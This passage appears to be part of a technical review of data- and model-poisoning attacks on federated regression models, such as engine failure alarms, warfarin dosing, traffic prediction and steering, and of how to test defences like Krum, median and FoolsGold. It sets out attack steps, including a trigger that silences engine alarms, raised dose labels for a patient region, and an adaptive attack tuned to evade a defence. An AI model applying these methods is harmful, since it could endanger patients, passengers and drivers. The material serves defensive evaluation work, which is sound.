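2. In the last cycle of each, it sets the temperature at the compressor outlet to 3.5 standard deviations below average. This cold reading is the trigger.
3. It changes the remaining life to 125 cycles and the alarm label to "no".
4. It trains normally and sends the update.

Most windows come from engines that are not close to failure, so their alarm label is already "no". If 15% of windows come from engines close to failure, as in the test data, the attacker changes the alarm label on only 4.5% of its own windows, or about 1% of all windows in the federation.

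In the other attacks, one client flips every alarm label, one client multiplies its honest update by −10 or −2, or two clients each multiply theirs by −10. The table shows the error in predicted life (RMSE, in cycles) on clean test data and, in the last row, how often the trigger silenced the alarm for an engine close to failure. All figures are averages over five runs. The median and the trimmed mean share a column because with four clients both average the middle two values.

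| Attack | FedAvg | Median or trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| Flipped alarm labels | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| One update times −10 | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| One update times −2 | 73.6 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Two updates times −10 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Backdoor | 16.9 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Backdoor: alarm silenced | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |

Under FedAvg, the backdoor silenced the alarm almost every time and left the clean error nearly unchanged. Krum cut its success about fifteenfold.

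These success rates are for the alarm, which is a classifier. The attacker also falsified the remaining life, but Mitra and colleagues report the error in predicted life only for inputs without the trigger. If the trigger raised the prediction to 125 cycles for an engine with 20 left, the error would be 105 cycles. Under NASA's scoring rule for this task, the penalty for a prediction $d$ cycles too high is $e^{d/10} - 1$, which is about 36,000 here, whereas the penalty for a prediction 10 cycles too low is about 1.2. If the predicted life instead stayed near 20, it would contradict the alarm's output, because the alarm should sound at 30 cycles or below. An airline could then catch the attack by checking whether the two outputs agree.

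The results of the label-flipping attack suggest that the predicted life would not be safe. The attacker left every life label correct, but the error in predicted life under FedAvg still rose from 16.6 to 28.7 cycles. The two outputs share all but the last layer of the network, so an attack on one can also damage the other.

The two scaling attacks gave similar errors but affect training differently. If all clients' honest updates were equal, multiplying one of the four by −10 would move the model by (3 − 10)/4 = −1.75 times the normal step, which is backwards from the first round. Multiplying it by −2 would move the model by +0.25 times the normal step, which is slow but in the right direction. The −2 attack's error of 73.6 may therefore reflect unfinished training. The same attack gave an error of 44.4 on a harder version of the task, which had two and a half times as many engines and so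 more training steps per round.

### Why Krum did well with four clients

Krum's guarantee against $f$ attackers requires more than $2f + 2$ clients, so four are too few even for one attacker. With $n = 4$ and $f = 1$, each client's score is the distance from its update to that update's single nearest neighbour. The two closest updates in a round are each other's nearest neighbours, so they tie for the lowest score and the server uses one of them.

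The way Mitra and colleagues divided the engines among clients probably helped Krum. The attacker was one of the two clients with both types of wear. The two clients with only compressor wear were honest and had similar data, so their updates may often have been the closest pair whatever the attacker sent. Krum's error was identical to two decimals under three of the attacks, which Mitra and colleagues attribute to the server choosing the same clients each time.

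The error in the backdoor row differs from the error in those three. The paper attributes this to Krum consistently rejecting the backdoored update, but consistent rejection should have produced the same error in all four rows. The backdoored update therefore probably affected Krum's choice in some rounds, unless adding the trigger also changed the random numbers used elsewhere in training.

Krum's reliance on one client per round also made its results erratic. In one of the five runs under the untargeted attacks, its error was about 41 cycles because the server chose an honest client whose model fitted the other engines badly.

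The test with two malicious clients provides little evidence about collusion. These clients make up half of the federation, a share at which no aggregation rule can guarantee anything. The median failed because both malicious values usually lay on the same side of the honest ones, so one of them was among the middle two. Krum succeeded because each attacker multiplied its own update by −10, which also multiplied the distance between the two updates by ten. If both attackers had sent the same vector, that distance would have been zero and Krum would have chosen the vector.

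With two attackers among six clients, Krum's error was 20.6, the median's 37.3 and the trimmed mean's 84.0. The trimmed mean dropped only one value from each end, too few for two attackers. Dropping two would have made it identical to the median, so its higher error comes from the trim setting. With one backdoor attacker among six clients, the attack succeeded 45.8% of the time under FedAvg, 18.2% under the trimmed mean, 11.6% under the median and 3.4% under Krum.

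All the defences did worse on the harder data, in which engines operate under six sets of flight conditions. With four clients, the backdoor succeeded 99.9% of the time under FedAvg, 92.6% under the median and 16.1% under Krum. Krum's error in predicted life was 27.3 cycles, compared with 20.3 for FedAvg without an attack.

The attacker did not try to evade Krum. Mitra and colleagues call this the most important limit on their results. They cite an attack that poisons only a few layers and gets past Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and FLAME with up to 97% success.

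### Personalised models as a defence

Mitra and colleagues also tested FedRep, a form of personalised federated learning in which clients share the layers that extract features and keep their output layers private.

1. Each client freezes the shared layers and trains its own output layers for one pass over its data.
2. It then freezes the output layers and trains the shared layers for one pass.
3. It sends only the change in the shared layers, which the server averages.

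FedRep was designed for honest clients with different data. The average error was 17.9 cycles when each client trained separately and 13.8 when their data was pooled. Mitra and colleagues report that FedRep, with an error of 15.0, closed 70% of this gap and that FedAvg closed none. But their FedAvg figure comes from a single run with an error of 17.95. The five-run average in the table above is 16.6, which means FedAvg closed about 32% of the gap. Mitra and colleagues also tested each personalised model only on its own client's type of engine, which is easier, so FedRep's advantage is probably smaller than they report.

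A private output layer did not protect honest clients from the backdoor. With FedRep, the trigger suppressed the alarm 63.3% of the time at honest clients and 61.6% at the attacker's own. The poison was in the shared layers, and every client's output layer relies on their features.

The drop from 94.9% to 63.3% is not reliable protection either. The researchers kept the model from whichever round scored best on the test data, and the backdoor's success rate at honest clients ranged from 14% in a run stopped at round 11 to 100% in one stopped at round 45. An airline has no reason to expect its training to stop before the backdoor becomes effective.

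Using Krum to aggregate the shared layers lowered the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%. It also raised the error in predicted life under attack from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles, because the server discarded three of the four updates. Early stopping explains only part of the improvement. Runs with the combined defence stopped between rounds 14 and 22, and the backdoor succeeded at most 6.4% of the time at honest clients, whereas it succeeded 60% of the time in a run with FedRep alone that stopped at round 21.

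Krum seems to provide nearly all the protection. With Krum alone, the attack success rate was 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 10 points over five runs, so the difference from 2.8% could be chance. The combination was slightly worse than Krum alone with six clients (4.2% against 3.4%) and slightly better on the harder data (14.7% against 16.1%).

Private output layers might help more against some false regression labels than others. If a client adds the same amount to every label, it can fit the shift by changing the bias of its output layer, which it never shares. A shift that affects only worn engines is harder to fit this way, so more of it would probably reach the shared layers. An attacker who alters updates directly can still poison those layers. Mitra and colleagues did not test either kind of label shift.

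### Raising drug doses for some patients

In *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, a master's thesis at Delft, Simonov (2024) measured the error of a continuous output in the poisoned region. The thesis used linear regression for two tasks, predicting house prices from 1,121 examples and warfarin doses from 4,683.

The region is defined by ranges of the inputs, such as a patient's weight and genotype, rather than a range of the output. The attack ranks the inputs by how strongly they influence the label, then narrows their ranges one input at a time until the region holds about a tenth of the data. The attacker then raises the labels in that region, in one version to the highest value in the dataset. The attacker doesn't alter the inputs, so the error affects any patient whose inputs fall in the region.

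The federation had ten clients, of which one to six were malicious. In one version of the experiment, only malicious clients held data from the targeted region. The table shows the results for that version without any defence, with labels scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Task | Malicious clients | Effect in the targeted region |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin dose | 1 of 10 | Predicted dose at least 80% higher |
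| Warfarin dose | 5 of 10 | Predicted dose up to 450% higher, MSE of 0.13 |
| House price | 1 of 10 | Almost none |
| House price | 5 of 10 | Predicted price doubled, MSE of 0.05 |

An MSE of 0.13 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.36, more than a third of the range of doses. The MSE for other patients stayed below 0.01. When honest clients also held their share of the region's data, the attack was much weaker, as in the earlier backdoor experiments on images, and a single attacker had little effect on either task.

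Simonov also tested FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. With two to six attackers, it reduced the region's MSE to below 0.01, about the same as elsewhere. With one attacker, the attack was stronger with FoolsGold than with no defence because, as in the earlier example of nine similar honest cars, the honest clients lost weight for resembling one another. For a small group of hospitals or airlines, a single bad member is probably the most likely threat.

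Two features of the experiment favour FoolsGold. First, all the malicious clients targeted the same region with the same kind of false label, which made their updates alike. Colluding clients could each poison a different part of the region, and Simonov left attacks on different regions for later work. Second, the model was linear, so when FoolsGold excludes the only clients with data from a region, the model extends the trend it has learned elsewhere. A neural network may behave quite differently on hairpin bends if no remaining car has driven one.

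Simonov also tried to find the false labels in a central dataset by flagging examples with unusually large errors. On the warfarin data, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell from 0.96 with 1.4% of the data poisoned to 0.70 with 6.9% poisoned. As with TRIM, more poison pulled the fitted model towards the false labels, which made those labels look less unusual.

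### Fake base stations in a mobile network

Mobile operators predict how much data each base station will carry to prevent congestion. Zheng and Li, in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, designed an attack for malicious stations that do not cooperate or see one another's data. Each station starts from the reverse of the last global update, trains it to increase the squared error on its own data, and scales the result. They report that their attacks could raise the MSE to almost any level. Their own defence, which checks for updates of abnormal length, did best overall against the federated attack.

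Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would find it easier to add fake stations than to take over real ones. They used internet traffic from 100 stations in Milan, with 20% fake stations. In their attack, called fake traffic injection, the attacker chooses a base model $\hat{\theta}$ and every fake station sends

$$\theta_{\text{fake}} = \theta_t + \eta\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current global model. The algorithm starts with $\eta = 10$ and raises it whenever doing so takes the fake model further from the global one. A higher $\eta$ always does, so the algorithm adds 5, then 2.5, and so on, and $\eta$ approaches 20. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the update looks normal.

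It is easy to see why plain averaging fails. If a fifth of the stations send this update and the honest ones barely move, the difference between the global model and the base model is multiplied each round by

$$1 - 0.2 \times 20 = -3$$

The model overshoots the base model and ends up three times as far away on the other side. After ten rounds, it is 59,000 times as far away.

The table shows the mean absolute error, which the paper caps at 100. MPAF is the earlier attack with fake clients.

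| Rule | No attack | Zheng and Li | MPAF | Fake traffic injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.211 | 0.698 | 100 | 100 |
| Median | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.211 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.211 | 0.239 | 0.212 | 100 |
| Krum | 0.221 | 0.225 | 100 | 100 |
| FLTrust | 0.242 | 3.182 | 100 | 100 |
| GLID | 0.211 | 0.212 | 0.211 | 72.4 |

The median did well except under fake traffic injection. GLID, the paper's own defence, was the only rule that kept the error below the cap under that attack, but the error was still more than 300 times the normal one, too high for the model to be useful to an operator.

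### How could a median collapse?

The result for the median is hard to reconcile with how a median works. If 20 of 100 stations send extreme values for a parameter, all on the same side, the median of the 100 values is at about the 38th or 62nd percentile of the honest ones. It therefore cannot leave the range of the honest values in any round, however large $\eta$ is.

Small shifts can add up over many rounds, as earlier attacks on the median showed. But this attack always pulls each parameter towards its value in the base model, and the pull reverses if the parameter passes that value. At worst, drift could therefore take the model close to the base model. Unless the base model has extreme parameters or training becomes unstable, that should not raise the error to almost 500 times its normal level. The paper does not state the number of rounds, so readers cannot calculate how far the model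 could have drifted.

The MPAF column makes drift even less plausible. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, MPAF also pushes the model along the line between its current and initial parameters, with a factor of 1,000. A median does not depend on how far away an extreme value is. If both attacks push towards the same base model, fake traffic injection should move the median no further than MPAF does, yet the error is at least 100 under fake traffic injection and 0.211 under MPAF.

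Krum's results are also puzzling. If the server sets Krum to tolerate 20 malicious stations out of 100, each station's score is the sum of the distances from its update to its 78 nearest neighbours. An honest station's neighbours can all be honest, but there are only 19 other malicious stations near a malicious one, so at least 59 of its neighbours must be honest. If the fake updates are far from the honest ones, every malicious station therefore gets a much worse score, and Krum should reject them all.

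Some of the reported MAEs are also larger than the corresponding RMSEs, which is impossible for the same errors on the same scale. For GLID under fake traffic injection, the MAE is 72.4, but the reported MSE of 27.5 gives an RMSE of 5.2. FLTrust's figures under the attack by Zheng and Li have the same problem.

The collapse is therefore more likely to be due to a coding error or an unreported setting than to a weakness in the median. The results with fewer fake stations are more believable. Under fake traffic injection, the median's error was 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%, the kind of gradual increase that small shifts within the honest range would produce.

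### Combining predictions instead of parameters

The server could also collect predictions from clients instead of combining their parameters. *Byzantine-resilient federated online learning for Gaussian process regression* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) applies this approach to Gaussian processes, which predict from nearby training examples. For each input, a Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu$, which is its prediction, and a variance $\sigma^2$, which is large when there is little similar training data.

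1. Each client computes a mean and a variance for every input in an agreed test set and sends them to the server.
2. For each input, the server sorts the means and marks the largest and smallest share $\beta$ of them. It does the same for the variances.
3. It discards every client marked in either list and combines the remaining set $I$, giving more weight to confident predictions:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i \in I} 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

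4. It sends the result back. Under one version of the method, each client uses it only for inputs where the combined variance is lower than its own.

The server has to trim the variances as well, because a malicious client could otherwise claim near-perfect confidence and dominate the average. The two steps together can discard a share of up to $4\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below a quarter. It must also be at least $\alpha$, the share of malicious clients, so that every surviving mean and variance lies within the range of the honest ones. The bound on the extra error caused by an attack contains the factor $2\alpha/(1-4\beta)$. With $\alpha = \beta$, this factor rises from 0.33 for 10% malicious clients to 2 for 20%, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

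This approach suits a model with a single output, because each prediction is one number in known units. If nine cars predict a steering angle of 20 degrees for an image and the tenth predicts 15, the server can measure the disagreement directly and link it to a specific bend. A robust average of a million parameters can be wrong in any of them, and a small change in parameters may cause a large change in the steering angle. Clients can also use different kinds of models.

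Combining predictions may also help with rare regions. In the earlier ten-car example, the attacker supplied half of the frames showing sharp left-hand bends, but it has only one vote in ten when the server combines predictions. But the nine honest cars would have to learn sharp bends well enough from 20 frames each, which a neural network may not manage.

The method has a familiar problem: it can discard honest clients whose data is unusual. Suppose nine of ten cars have never driven a certain hairpin and predict 2 degrees with a standard deviation of 15. The tenth has driven it often and predicts 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3. Weighting by confidence alone gives 15.2 degrees. With $\beta = 0.1$, the server discards the tenth car because it has both the highest mean and the lowest variance, so the result is 2 degrees. The tenth car can keep its own better prediction, but the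 other nine learn nothing from it.

A server could apply the same idea to neural networks by running each car's model on a shared set of images and taking the median of the predicted angles for each image. The images would not need labels, but they would have to include the rare bends. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only to Gaussian processes whose clients all learn the same underlying function, so they would not cover this version.

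### Results by task

The table summarises the main results. Only Simonov reports the error in a poisoned region separately, and none of these studies tests labels that are wrong by just a few per cent.

| Study and task | Attack | Malicious share | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues, engine life | Backdoor | 1 of 4 | None | Alarm silenced 94.9% of the time, triggered life error not reported |
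| Same | Backdoor | 1 of 4 | Krum | Alarm silenced 6.4% of the time |
| Same | Backdoor | 1 of 4 | Personalised models | Alarm silenced 63.3% of the time |
| Same | Backdoor | 1 of 4 | Krum and personalised models | Alarm silenced 2.8% of the time |
| Same | Updates times −10 | 2 of 4 | Krum | RMSE of 24.0 cycles, but the attackers did not align their updates |
| Simonov, warfarin dose and house price | Raised labels in one region | 1 of 10 | FoolsGold | Attack stronger than with no defence |
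| Same | Raised labels in one region | 2 to 6 of 10 | FoolsGold | MSE in the region below 0.01 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mobile traffic | Zheng and Li's attack | 20% | Median | MAE of 0.217, compared with 0.211 without an attack |
| Same | Fake traffic injection | 20% | Median | MAE of at least 100, probably unreliable |
| Same | Fake traffic injection | 20% | GLID | MAE of 72.4, inconsistent with the reported MSE |
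| Zhang and colleagues, Gaussian processes | Arbitrary predictions | Under 25% | Trimmed predictions | Proof that surviving predictions lie within the honest range |

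## How to test a defence for a safety-critical regression task

Nearly all the experiments so far report an average error, which hardly changes when the model's steering is 5 degrees off on sharp left-hand bends. To show that a defence works on those bends, a test has to measure the error there separately. It also needs an attack that targets those bends, and a way to tell whether a car using the poisoned model would stay in its lane.

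### Error in each label region

The tester divides the test frames into regions by true steering angle and reports the mean signed error and mean absolute error for each region, along with the overall average. The signed error shows a consistent push to one side, and the absolute error also reveals pushes that cancel out. For example, suppose a region's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If an attacker moves half of the predictions 5 degrees left and the other half 5 degrees right, the mean signed error stays at zero, but the mean absolute error rises from 2.4 to 5.1 degrees.

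Average accuracy can hide large differences between models in particular situations. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared three networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. All three were right between 90.0% and 90.4% of the time on straight stretches, but 32%, 49% and 51% of the time in turns. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) recommends that tests of federated defences report results for each class and each client. For regression, tests can report results for each range of label values instead of each class.

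Suppose a test set has 5,000 frames and 100 of them (2%) fall in one region. If individual predictions are typically off by 3 degrees, the standard error of the region's mean signed error is $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$ degrees. A 5-degree bias is almost 17 times that, so it would be easy to detect.

Testing many regions raises the risk of false alarms. With 50 regions and the usual 5% limit of 1.96 standard errors, about 92% of unbiased models would fail in at least one region. Dividing the 5% among the 50 regions (the Bonferroni correction) raises the limit to 3.29 standard errors. The table shows what each test can find.

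| Test | Frames in the region | Standard error | Alarm limit | Bias found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region with 2% of frames | 100 | 0.30° | 0.59° | 0.84° |
| 50 regions with 2% each | 100 | 0.30° | 0.99° | 1.24° |
| 50 regions with 2% each, 20 frames per bend | 100 | 0.97° | 3.20° | 4.02° |
| 50 regions, one with only 0.1% | 5 | 1.34° | 4.41° | 5.54° |

The third row assumes that the 100 frames come from five bends and that errors on the same bend have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 frames then provide only as much information as about ten independent ones. In the last row, the test would miss a 5-degree bias about a third of the time. Detecting a 2-degree bias there would take about 39 independent frames. Collecting them would take about 39,000 frames of ordinary driving, so it is cheaper to send a test driver to roads where such frames are common.

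Researchers can do better than an operator because they can train a second model without the attack. Subtracting one model's predictions from the other's on the same frames removes label noise and any bias the model would have had without the attack.

### What counts as a successful attack

A backdoor's success rate means little in regression unless the tester states how large an error counts. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, altered a steering model's parameters in a computer's memory, without any federated training. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 30 degrees of the correct angle, because this gave the unaltered model an accuracy close to that reported in earlier work. The trigger was meant to produce an angle of 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees. With that tolerance, about a third of triggered images counted as successes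 before the model was altered.

Codevilla and colleagues tried two other rules. One counts an error when the prediction is off by at least 10% of the true angle. The other sorts angles into left, straight and right, and counts an error when the prediction falls in the wrong group. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) uses the second rule with a boundary at the midpoint of its steering range. The table applies these rules, and the one Müller and colleagues used for warfarin, to a true angle of 20 degrees.

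| Source of the rule | What counts as an error | Does a prediction of 15° count? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | More than 20% from the correct value | Yes |
| Costales and colleagues | More than 30 degrees from the correct angle | No |
| Codevilla and colleagues, relative rule | At least 10% from the correct angle | Yes |
| Aich and colleagues, three groups | Wrong group | No |

The relative rule is too strict on straight roads, where 10% of the angle is close to zero. In Codevilla and colleagues' detailed results, every model failed it on at least 89% of frames.

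A better tolerance starts from how far the car may drift. If the steering wheel is off by $\delta$ radians while the car travels a distance $s$, a car with wheelbase $L$ and steering ratio $\rho$ moves sideways by about

$$d = \frac{\delta\,s^2}{2\rho L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_{\max} = \frac{2\rho L\,d_{\max}}{s^2}$$

A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. If ordinary driving uses about half of that, the model's error can move the car about another 0.4 metres before it leaves the lane. Assuming a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a steering ratio of 15 and two seconds before anything corrects the error, the tolerance is as follows.

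| Speed | Distance in two seconds | Largest steering error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 16.7 m | 6.7° |
| 54 km/h | 30 m | 2.1° |
| 90 km/h | 50 m | 0.7° |

No single tolerance in degrees suits every speed. At 54 km/h, an error of 30 degrees would move the car almost six metres.

Applying the limit to single frames would be a mistake, because a clean model with a typical error of 3 degrees exceeds 2.1 degrees to the left on about a quarter of frames, even though these errors mostly cancel out over a bend. Codevilla and colleagues proposed a metric that multiplies each signed error by the car's speed and adds up the results over several time steps. For an ordinary car, this sum is closer to the error in heading, and adding up the heading errors in the same way gives the sideways drift. The tester can then count the bends on which the drift exceeds 0.4 metres and subtract the count for a model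 trained without the attack.

For engines, the tolerance should be one-sided. Mitra and colleagues point out that a missed failure can kill people, while an unnecessary grounding only costs money. If an airline removes an engine when its predicted life falls to 30 flights, an engine whose life is overestimated by 30 flights or more will fail before it is removed.

### Attacks designed for the defence

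A weak attack makes any defence look good. *Decoding FL Defenses* found that one published attack had no effect even on plain averaging when there were many clients and their data came from real users of a website. Any test should therefore also run the same attack against plain averaging, to show that it does harm when there is no defence. The paper also calls for adaptive attacks and presents one against FLDetector.

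For a label region, an adaptive attack could work like this.

1. The attacker picks a region and a direction, and trains on labels shifted by a few degrees.
2. It adds a penalty to its loss for whatever the server checks, such as the distance to an honest update or the error on trusted data.
3. It runs a copy of the defence on clean data from the clients it controls, and enlarges the shift until the copy starts to reject the update.
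4. It repeats this every time the server selects one of its clients.

A useful test measures the largest regional bias that gets past the defence at each share of malicious clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that assuming attackers can see honest clients' updates makes poisoning look feasible where it may not be. Testers can address this by running the attack both with and without that access.

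Results also depend on when the tester measures them. Besides the average success rate near the end of an attack, Dao and colleagues report the highest rate in any round and how long the backdoor lasts after the attack stops. When they tested a defence that reverses the direction of suspicious updates against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was only 11%, but the highest was 100%, and the backdoor lasted for 97 rounds after the attack stopped. An operator who released the model in the worst round would have had no protection. In regression, the tester could plot the regional bias for every round.

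Dao and colleagues also found mistakes in published attack code. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image, which a real attacker cannot do. When they corrected a similar error in A3FL, the attack became much weaker. Testers could easily make the same kind of mistake with label shifts, so they should apply the shifts in degrees of steering angle, before any rescaling, and keep them within the range the steering wheel can reach.

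### How many malicious clients to assume

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for at most 0.1% of clients to be malicious, partly because of the cost of an attack. Each phone costs about $25, and the attacker then has to break into it, evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Anyone able to do this at scale could make more money by stealing passwords. An insider who could corrupt a tenth of all phones could probably corrupt the server as well.

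They tested their more realistic shares of malicious clients on handwriting from 34,000 simulated clients, 50 of which took part in each round. With a limit on the length of updates, attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even after 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients altering their updates, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points with this limit, and not at all with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. This is good evidence that simple defences are enough against untargeted attacks on a very large fleet.

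Their evidence for plain averaging is weaker, because they scored each run by its best accuracy in any round. When 0.01% of clients are malicious, about one round in 200 includes one of them, and a single hugely enlarged update then ruins the model. The best accuracy comes from a round before that happens. An operator who keeps old models and tests them could go back to a good one, but with a regional attack, the clean error does not show which models are good.

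The argument does not extend to targeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted ones, and they concede in their appendix that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. An attacker with a small share of the fleet can also control a large share of the cars that supply data on a rare driving situation. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, 0.1% is 100 cars. If all 100 supply data on hairpin bends and only 500 honest cars do, the attacker controls a sixth of the cars supplying that data.

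The suggested cap on the amount of data per client would help less here than against untargeted attacks. A malicious car allowed 1,000 frames could fill its quota with hairpin frames, as many as 50 honest cars would supply if each had 20.

Small federations need their own test. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on a simulated group of companies, but they assumed that a small share of the companies' customers was malicious, and their example had 50 companies. Their result is weak evidence about a federation of four airlines in which one falsifies its own records. A test for a car fleet could make 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of clients malicious, while a test for a consortium should use one and then two malicious members.

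### Letting the model drive

Even the error in each region is only an indirect measure of how a car will drive. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well offline error predicts driving by training 45 steering models and running them in the Carla simulator. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between a model's error on recorded drives and its rate of completed trips was only 0.39 in size for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error. They left out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, which probably lowered these figures, but a test of defences also compares mostly models that look good offline.

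Two of their models had similar errors on recorded drives, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. In another comparison, training on equal numbers of frames from eight ranges of steering angle raised the share of trips completed in the new town from 36% to 56%, but barely changed the squared error.

A simple model explains part of this. Suppose a network steers back towards the middle of the lane by $k$ degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. If poisoning adds a bias of $b$ degrees, the car drifts until the correction cancels the bias, which happens $b/k$ metres from the middle. With a 5-degree bias, a network with $k = 10$ ends up half a metre from the middle, and one with $k = 2$ ends up 2.5 metres away, outside its lane. Good drivers rarely leave the middle, so their recordings contain little information about $k$. When Codevilla and colleagues added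 images from cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, the correlation between squared error and completed trips rose from 0.39 to 0.77.

In a later, harder test, Aich and colleagues compared 82 models, many of them variants of the same network, by driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions. The correlation with this score was 0.22 for the three-group rule, 0.56 for the relative rule and 0.69 for their own metric. Their metric gives more weight to frames where the model's predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. This weighting could make the metric worse under poisoning, because a model trained on consistent false labels may be confident in the region where it is wrong.

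*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a much stronger rank correlation, 0.90, between a composite score on recorded drives and driving performance in a simulator. The composite covers collisions, progress and other aspects of driving, but the study compared only eight methods, and some of them still ranked differently in the simulator. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the lowest error on recorded drives was not the best driver, though the one with the highest error was the worst. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats results on recorded drives as auxiliary evidence, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises using both real recordings and a simulator in which other road users react. None of these studies included poisoned models. The errors of poisoned models are more consistent than those of honest ones, so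 they probably do more harm for the same average error.

Researchers have only begun to test federated driving models in this way. Lian and López trained clients on different simulated towns, with no malicious clients, and tested the resulting models on 220 routes. After one round of plain averaging, the model had a driving score of 7. After five rounds it scored 58.5, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on all the data in one place.

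Their results also show that a single metric can be misleading. After one round, plain averaging had the best infraction score of any method, 0.93, because its cars covered only 8% of the route and had little chance to break rules.

These models still drive too poorly for a small attack to be detectable. After five rounds, the model trained with plain averaging completed 55 of 220 routes (25%). If poisoning lowered this to 20%, the five-point drop would be only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, about four points. The benchmark scores abilities such as overtaking and emergency braking but has no category for sharp bends. A regional test needs its own routes, with many bends in the targeted range, and should record how far the car drifts on each bend. If a car stays in its lane on 100 bends, we can be 95% confident only that it would leave the lane on fewer than 3%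 of similar bends. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 bends without a failure.

### Unusual honest clients, repeated runs and the cost of a defence

The tester should divide the training data by car, driver or region, as Lian and López did with towns, and give a few honest clients most of the frames from the targeted bends. The tester also needs to run the defence without an attack to measure the harm it does by excluding those clients. Dao and colleagues train a model from scratch in this way and compare its accuracy with that of plain averaging. For steering, the comparison should cover every region. A defence that raises the error on hairpins by 3 degrees when every client is honest may do as much damage there as the attack it is meant to stop.

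The same report should include a detector's false alarms. Dao and colleagues measure them separately in rounds without malicious clients. In rounds with malicious clients, only 4% of the clients FLAME flagged under one attack on CIFAR-10 were malicious. Flagging clients at random would have given about 15%. Multi-Krum reached 83%, but only because the researchers gave it the number of malicious clients in each round.

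All of this has to be repeated with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Mitra and colleagues list nine earlier studies of federated learning for engines and other industrial equipment, none of which reported results from three or more seeds. Lian and López used three seeds, and their method's score for giving way was 46.7%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between seeds.

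Three seeds are too few to detect small regional errors. Suppose the bias in a region varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 degree. With three runs under attack and three without, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.3 degrees, which is more than the tolerance at 54 km/h. With ten of each, it is about 0.9 degrees. The tester should also publish the worst run, since the operator will release only one model and cannot know whether its seed was lucky.
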